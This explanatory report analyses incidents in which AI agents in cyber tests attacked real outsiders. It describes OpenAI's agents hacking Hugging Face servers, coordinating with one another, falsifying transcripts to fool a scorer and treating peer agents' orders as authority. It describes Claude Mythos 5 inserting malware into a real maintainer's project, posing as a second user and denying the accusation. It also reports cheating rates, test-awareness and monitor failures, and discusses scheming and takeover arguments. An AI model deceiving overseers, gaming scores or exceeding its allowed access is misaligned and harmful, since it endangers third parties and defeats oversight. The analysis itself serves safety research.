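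METR counted 533 agents that were active during this period and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly, and newcomers to the board also joined quickly. By that afternoon the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other internal data.

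It is hard to say which agent chose the victim. One asked about a dataset, another found the credentials and then a way in, and the rest joined because the attack was working. The agent that set up a place on the board to organise the attack had been working on a different project, and switched after seeing proof that the first break-in had succeeded. DeepSeek's agent had been similarly practical, picking n8n because the program looked easy to attack.

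The decision to escalate was spread out in the same way. The agents at Hugging Face went from asking for a dataset to taking over servers in about two days, and no human knew that the question of escalating had come up. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, a person read Claude's report before approving each break-in.

### What they hoped to find

By the time the attack began, any agent could already calculate the flag that solved its task without hacking anything. The agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within four hours of the board's first message, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team.

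The agents did not expect that to be enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, to check whether they had used the specified weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in the transcript and fail the agent.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the calculated flag. Instead, the agents spent days trying to defeat a scorer that did not exist. They tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the grading. This effort led them to attack Hugging Face, in case records of earlier ExploitGym attempts showed how the scorer worked.

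METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
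| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, with an average of almost four. The AI classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30 per cent. METR's researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions, as did early coverage. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described models hacking Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR's version seems closer to the truth for many of the agents, which were already confident that their tasks were impossible and so had no solution to steal. But the distinction is blurry, because the same records could have helped with either aim, and in both versions the agents were trying to pass.

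They also knew that they were breaking the rules. METR found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended, and it saw no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, which fits poorly with these findings. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark fits the transcripts, since the agents were seeking information and METR describes no attempt to do damage for its own sake.

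### When Hugging Face stopped being useful

If the agents were seeking Hugging Face's data only to pass the test, they should have stopped once it proved useless. The best example is the agent that coordinated much of the research into cheating. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and it took over the founder's notes on 9 July. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It sent some agents to Hugging Face with instructions but was not one of the main coordinators of the attack there.

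This coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the ones running the practice programs, which would let agents replace those programs with the easier versions they had built. It thought a connection was unlikely and told other agents to report back even if they found nothing. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The coordinator's loss of interest is what one would expect if Hugging Face was only a means to another goal. An agent whose goal was to control the company's servers would have had no reason to lose interest, because the servers were still there and the other agents were getting deeper into them. But METR notes that the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards. It may have run out of budget or finished its task, in which case it might not have lost interest at all.

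The wider decline in activity is ambiguous for a similar reason. METR attributes it partly to a lack of useful information about the scorer, and partly to a large fraction of the agents stopping at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that it had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped, but METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs.

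Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. METR quotes or paraphrases three reactions. One agent considered getting a new login token but decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded. The third posted on the board that its token no longer worked. All three treated losing access to Hugging Face as a technical problem, though three extracts are too few to show how hundreds of agents reacted.

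The agents' attempts to hide their commands also had a narrow purpose. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all the examples it found were small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated reason for the tampering was to fool the automated scorer, and they only rarely wrote about hiding from people. An agent secretly working against its developers would have had more reason to worry about people than about the scorer.

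### Work for the "collective"

Although the attack served the test, much of the agents' behavior is hard to explain by each agent's wish to pass. They freely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit and called other agents peers or a "collective". According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One of them wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

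The agents also took orders from one another. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. In one episode described by OpenAI, an agent had paused because it thought it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more authority than it did.

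Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the rest. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to crash its practice program to see whether an easier copy would replace it. If this didn't work, the agent would almost certainly have failed its task. Others submitted their work early, leaving behind a script that might report how the scorer ran. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left, sometimes by putting heavy pressure on them. One agent promised to crash its program, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the results could save hundreds. The first agent decided to go ahead, but METR did not confirm that it crashed the program.

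These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes to produce 3. The trade is worthwhile if the agent cares more than one three-hundredth as much about another agent's pass as about its own. An agent that cared only about itself would still refuse, so the volunteers apparently cared about other agents, though perhaps very little.

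Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. The agent that first suggested the reporting scripts prepared an ambitious one itself, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. There were exceptions, including an agent with a very large remaining budget that let others talk it into an experiment and was also poisoned.

Nobody had assigned the agents the goal of helping the board, and the work continued after individual agents had finished. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a successor, which used them to organise hundreds of other agents. But a week of agents trying to beat the same test can't establish that the system had a strategic goal of its own, because most of what the board did was useful for passing ExploitGym, or would have been if the agents had been right about the scorer.

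Training may explain much of the rest. OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents using an official communication tool. It believes its agents carried this habit into situations where they did not have the tool. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply as training went on. An agent trained to cooperate might treat a message from a stranger as one from a teammate, without having any plan for what the team should achieve.

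### Conflicts and wasted work

The agents in the "collective" also did not always cooperate. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI quotes one complaining that another agent's programs were blocking its queue on Hugging Face's servers and that the other agent had not responded. The agents had invented a system in which any agent could veto a risky action, but one of them allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

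The agents could not always tell one another apart. After one accidentally impersonated another and triggered something it had not intended, they began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction, apparently without checking the signature.

Much of the agents' work was wasted. They spent a long time trying to predict when their computers would reset, announced patterns after seeing very few resets, and hurried other agents' experiments to beat a wave of resets that never came. They built easier versions of many practice programs but, as far as METR could see, never got the test to use them. They wasted the most effort on trying to fool the imaginary scorer. An agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed, but it could not have told the others, because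 submitting normally ended an agent's run.

These failures make it less likely that the agents were following one plan, but they are weaker evidence against a common goal, because human organisations with a clear purpose also duplicate work and miss messages. The agents agreed fairly well on their goal, which was to beat the scorer, but much less well on how to divide the work.

### Refusals

Some agents refused to join the attack. One saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another avoided an agent posting on the board whose activity it judged malicious. A few took destructive action to stop other agents from transferring private data. But over 90 per cent of the established agents took part, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and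 decided to continue.

Other agents had reservations about particular tactics. One found email credentials on a computer that the agents had broken into and considered writing politely to the owner of a restricted dataset. It asked the board for consent, and agent 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). 38148c had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. Another agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it should not have had.

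METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there instead. The agents' ethical objections were therefore of little use to anyone who could have stopped them, though this doesn't show that the agents wanted to exclude humans.

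### The limits of the investigation

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the second visit, they were working with a set that turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board. The investigation was much better because OpenAI was willing to keep providing data.

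Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had. This problem is most likely to affect the reassuring findings, such as the finding that attempts to deceive people were rare.

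OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

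The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI had cut off access to the internal model after the incident, so the researchers could not run new experiments on it. They had records of what the agents did when Hugging Face looked useful, but could not test whether the same model would attack Hugging Face when doing so had nothing to do with its score.

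OpenAI investigated some of these questions itself and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had increased during training, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. This supports the view that training had taught the model to cheat by breaking into things, although the evidence comes from the company that trained it.

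### Reward hacking or loss of control

OpenAI's technical report treats the incident largely as reward hacking, a long-standing problem in AI research. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents that led them astray. The company's blog post, published the same day, called the attack a "warning shot" and said that models had reached a level that could allow "real loss of control".

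The combination was probably less rare than the technical report suggests. Perhaps a third of the test was impossible, and OpenAI had deliberately made the model persistent, so agents that could neither solve their tasks nor give up looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began exchanging messages. Agents had also built an earlier message board in May. OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing the system, but the people in charge of the repair didn't grasp its significance. When testing resumed, agents were communicating again within a day.

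People outside OpenAI disagreed about how to interpret the news. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" and asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, argued few people seemed ready to face the implications.

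Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought OpenAI's first announcement was more about publicity than admitting fault. He also told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The operator of the Cairn campaign, by contrast, meant to rob shops, even without knowing which ones. OpenAI was still responsible for running the test, but it had not decided to attack an outsider.

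The incident can be read as both reward hacking and loss of control. Reward hacking explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR's evidence for it is strong. Loss of control describes the position of the people who were supposed to be in charge. An internal OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents were only trying to pass a test but still broke into another company, and they would presumably have been no easier to stop if they had been pursuing a larger goal.

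OpenAI has since found that running its models with the instructions and software it uses in its products makes them much less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym, and can reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to break into things. The instructions and software are less reassuring as a safety measure, because a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and at Hugging Face one agent's success was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

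OpenAI first learned of unusual activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and only because agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model in a separate test. They had found access keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control.

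## Other tests in which models attacked real outsiders

About two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had been trying to deceive and hack people outside the test. In the worst case, a single agent attacked an open-source software project. Because only one agent was involved, it is easier to trace how it came to target its victim than it is in the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents took part.

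AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected cybersecurity users, took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the two models on these counts, because AISI had not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

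According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six outside internet providers and got past four CAPTCHAs to attack the exercise's intended target. It misused those companies' services but didn't try to break into the companies. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the AI developers' cybersecurity filters, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

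### From a keyword to a maintainer

The agent's task was to break into a simulated corporate network and retrieve a flag from one of its web servers, leaving a few listed parts of the network alone. The task did not mention GitHub or any outside developer, and nobody had told the agent to avoid deceiving people. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

Mythos 5 used the access to look for anything connected with the exercise. It found a GitHub project whose name matched a keyword from the simulated network's theme. That project led it to a second developer, whose email provider appeared in the network's DNS cache, a record of internet addresses recently looked up. Both matches were coincidences, and neither developer had any connection to AISI.

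The agent planned to slip malware into software that the second developer maintained, wait for a computer in the exercise to install the update, and take control of that computer. Taking over the project was an instrumental goal based on a mistake, because no computer in the exercise used the software. If the agent had succeeded in adding the malware, it would have infected the computers of people who worked on the project or downloaded it, without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

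The attack lasted 34 hours. Mythos 5 submitted a change to the project's code that combined a real bug fix with hidden malware. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked this supposed user. It also hid instructions to AI coding assistants in a GitHub post. A bystander, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and tried again with different malware. The maintainer rejected the change.

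AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits, much as OpenAI's agents had faced impossible tasks. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still took unsanctioned actions.

### Whether the model thought the people were real

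At one point Mythos 5 wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But it treated the developers as part of the exercise and called them "personas". Both could be true, since testers could have created a fictional developer on the real GitHub. AISI's first report therefore did not settle how far the agent understood that it was attacking real people.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) introduced a longer study of this question. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real and catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in its answers. The most common, in about 90 per cent of answers, treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or that the file was bait, although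 many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also cited the match between the project and the exercise's theme, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In some answers, it argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on one.

All the bad arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and true conclusions are easier to support with good arguments. But Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

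Unlike Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, Mythos 5 really was taking part in an authorised test. It acted as if the authorisation also covered an outsider, though no one had encouraged it to.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces that text with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the real internet, that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

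The researchers either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the attack. A simulator without internet access made up the responses to the model's commands, so nobody was at risk. They ran 225 continuations for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification, from no clarifications to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. But once it had about four clarifications, most of its answers to questions stated that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

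The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the model to undo what it had already done to the developers. With that section, Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, but the direct order evidently had much more effect than information about who would be hurt.

According to one of the 16 clarifications, no computer in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not reach the flag. An agent that saw the attack only as a means to the flag should have dropped it at that point, as the coordinator at Hugging Face appeared to do when it found no useful connection. Mythos 5 carried on, but the edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. It may have followed the existing plan without working out whether it still made sense, which would be a serious fault but not a sign of a separate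 goal.

As the attack continued, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was helping. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge whether anything Mythos 5 learned during the 25 runs justified this change. The new evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6 and favoured a link in 1. This is better evidence of biased reasoning than the list of bad arguments, because the model's answers moved against most of the evidence.

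Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

Mythos 5 answered questions about the attack and carried it out in separate runs that started from the same summary, so the copy that called the attack harmful was not the one that attacked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but it often attacked without writing anything about it. Press accounts have made this gap between words and actions sound more deliberate than the experiment shows. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the model agreeing that the attack would be harmful and "subsequently"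 going ahead.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never did. The results depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

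### Why the improvement in newer models is hard to interpret

All these runs began in the middle of an attack. To see whether models would reach that point by themselves, AISI created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with notes on many failed attempts. It then measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
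|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |

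Some models' low attack rates may understate how often they would attack under other conditions. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if the job were easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer ones.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment (whether they would respect the limits of the task). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2 per cent of runs. If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, its score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Suppose a newer model suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 30 per cent of the rest. Testers would measure an attack rate of 3 per cent,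 but the rate in ordinary use could be 30 per cent.

Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test would not fully solve this problem. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of alignment in 45 per cent of answers, far more often than it had mentioned one while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly described the responses to its commands as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, and it might have been more careful if it had believed real people were involved. Even so, its attacks broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has reported signs of such beliefs in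 0.76 per cent of its models' internal work.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic published results from its own replays on the same day as AISI. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI's replays measured whether a model would continue an attack that its notes presented as its own. Together, the results suggest that several models may continue such an attack even though they would seldom start one.

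Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. AISI's results can't settle this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation.

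According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true of this attack, which involved fake accounts and hidden malware. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

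That was one of four incidents Anthropic assessed in September. An outside company built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude had more reason there to think its targets were simulated, although Anthropic too found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Meta and Google have disclosed incidents of their own.

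### Cheating on other cyber tests

Attacks on strangers are an extreme form of cheating, which AISI sees regularly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. An automated monitor found that all five models in the study tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

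It is less clear how often models cheated by attacking the wrong system. AISI lists this among the common methods but gives no percentage in its text. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5 models mainly cheated this way or by searching the internet for solutions, while the Claude models more often tried to get around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI's category also includes attacks on the computer the model is running on, so even an exact figure would overstate the number of attacks on outsiders.

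In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. It chose AISI for much the same reason that OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face.

The models' own accounts were of limited help in explaining such choices. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of its cases.

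## Arguments over whether a misaligned system would form strategic goals

In AISI's and OpenAI's tests, agents attacked outsiders to finish jobs that people had given them. In the criminal cases, people supplied the purpose and often chose the victims too. Today's AI systems may have no aims of their own, but the criminal cases are poor evidence of that.

The people behind an attack collect the money or the secrets, so they have a reason to choose the target. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to name the ministry, however capable the agent is. Operators who cared less about whom they attacked were more willing to let the agent choose. The DeepSeek operator, for example, let an agent look for any system it could break into. Human target selection therefore mostly reflects what the operators wanted, and is weak evidence that a model could not have picked the victim.

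People kept some decisions for themselves because they doubted the AI's ability. Insiders at scam compounds thought the final stage of a romance scam took too much improvisation to delegate to AI. A better model could take over that stage without having any aim of its own.

Carrying out a criminal's plan doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal of its own. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden long-term goal. If models with and without such a goal would both obey the criminal 90 per cent of the time, watching the model obey should leave that estimate unchanged. The case for expecting strategic goals therefore rests mostly on how developers train AI systems and on what a capable planner would find useful.

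### From long tasks to lasting goals

People who expect misaligned systems to form strategic goals usually argue that training on long tasks produces systems that plan, and that some of these systems acquire goals that reach beyond the task. They add that resources, access and survival are useful for most such goals, and that a capable system would realise this and seek them.

Planning is the easiest step of the argument to accept. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, expected companies to build systems that plan, mainly because planning is useful. Running a business or an experiment takes planning, and customers will pay for an AI that can do it. Planning might also be the most efficient way to develop other abilities, or appear without anyone aiming for it. At the time, it was unclear whether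 language models planned at all. Mythos 5 has since spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a stranger's software as one step towards capturing a flag.

It is less obvious why a system that learned to do one job at a time would have goals that extend beyond that job. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "episode" for the period over which training actively pushes a model to get good results. If developers score a coding agent only on the finished program, the following week is outside the episode. An agent that writes a worse program to gain something next week gets a lower score, so training discourages doing this.

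Training could still accidentally produce a goal that extends further into the future than intended. An AI that learns to increase a company's sales over a year might come to value sales with no end date. If it also understood how its training worked, it might realize that scoring well now would protect this goal from change and bring it more influence later. The long-term goal would then lead it to score well, so training would no longer push against the goal. Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-term goal because such a goal would motivate high scores. He doubts this would happen easily, because training changes a model in tiny steps and each step would have to improve the score.

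Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals make the same things useful. Omohundro (2008) illustrated it with a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things only as a means to winning at chess, since it can't play while it is off and more computing power would help it win.

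Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired this idea with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). If he is right, becoming more intelligent would not by itself make the robot lose interest in chess. Carlsmith summarises Bostrom's list of useful intermediate goals as survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

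Carlsmith also describes a small example of the effect. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. This shows that training can teach a system to take control of resources it wasn't rewarded for holding, but not that the AIs wanted them after the game.

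For the last step, a system needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It must understand roughly what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off, and use that understanding in its plans. A program that only plays Go can't do this. It would be hard to keep the necessary knowledge out of a language model trained on much of the internet, because that text includes a great deal about computers, money and institutions.

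### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith's 2021 report set out six claims that, if all true, would mean an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each claim after the first assumes the earlier ones are true. The claims concern AI systems that can plan, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, research or persuasion.

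| Claim | What would have to be true by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build such systems at an affordable cost |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them |
| Difficulty | It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways because of problems with their objectives, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion in damage |
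| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe |

Carlsmith put the chance of all six claims being true at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022. He gave the first claim about 65 per cent, so his original estimate implied a roughly 8 per cent chance that the other five would all come true if the first did. He emphasises that these are personal guesses. They also cover much more than strategic goals, since a system could have a lasting goal of its own and never do a trillion dollars of damage.

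The 2023 report is about scheming, which means performing well in training as a way of getting power later. Carlsmith names three requirements:

- Situational awareness: the model understands that it is in training, what the training will reward and what the world is broadly like.
- Beyond-episode goals: the model cares what its actions lead to after the episode has ended.
- A power-motivated strategy: the model aims for reward within the episode because it believes this will give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve those later goals.

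He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, if developers use ordinary methods to train it on varied, long, real-world tasks. One of his reasons for doubt is that training might keep changing the model's goals even while it scores well, so playing along would not protect those goals. Another is that a schemer has to spend effort working out how today's task serves its long-term plan, which could lower its score.

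In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had previously been too vague about instrumental convergence. A system may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to. He now divides the requirements for an AI to "go rogue" into agency, motivation and incentives. For agency, the AI has to be able to plan, act on its plans, stick to them, and consider rogue options at all. For motivation, it has to care about outcomes over a long enough time to gain power and use it. For incentives, going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative.

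Carlsmith illustrates the last requirement with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. Suppose, with invented values, that keeping her job is worth 10 to her, a successful theft is worth 25 after allowing for her scruples, and failure is worth −40. Trying is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 40 = −7.5, less than the 10 from keeping her job, so she stays honest. She would need a chance of success above about 77 per cent to prefer stealing. Stronger scruples or a better job would raise that threshold, and better security would lower her chance of success.

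He thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation requirements, but he is much less sure about incentives. Classic arguments often imagine a system so powerful that a takeover would be easy and almost certain to succeed. A weaker system could fail, so it would often do better to cooperate even if it had a strategic goal.

### Useful does not mean pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises inferring what a system would do from what would help it. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other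 people's welfare.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues made the best-known attempt to support instrumental convergence with mathematics, by counting how many possible sets of rewards favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can turn itself off or enter a room with two possible final states. If being off and the two states in the room are each equally likely to be what the agent values most, the best state is in the room two times out of three, so most sets of rewards favour staying on.

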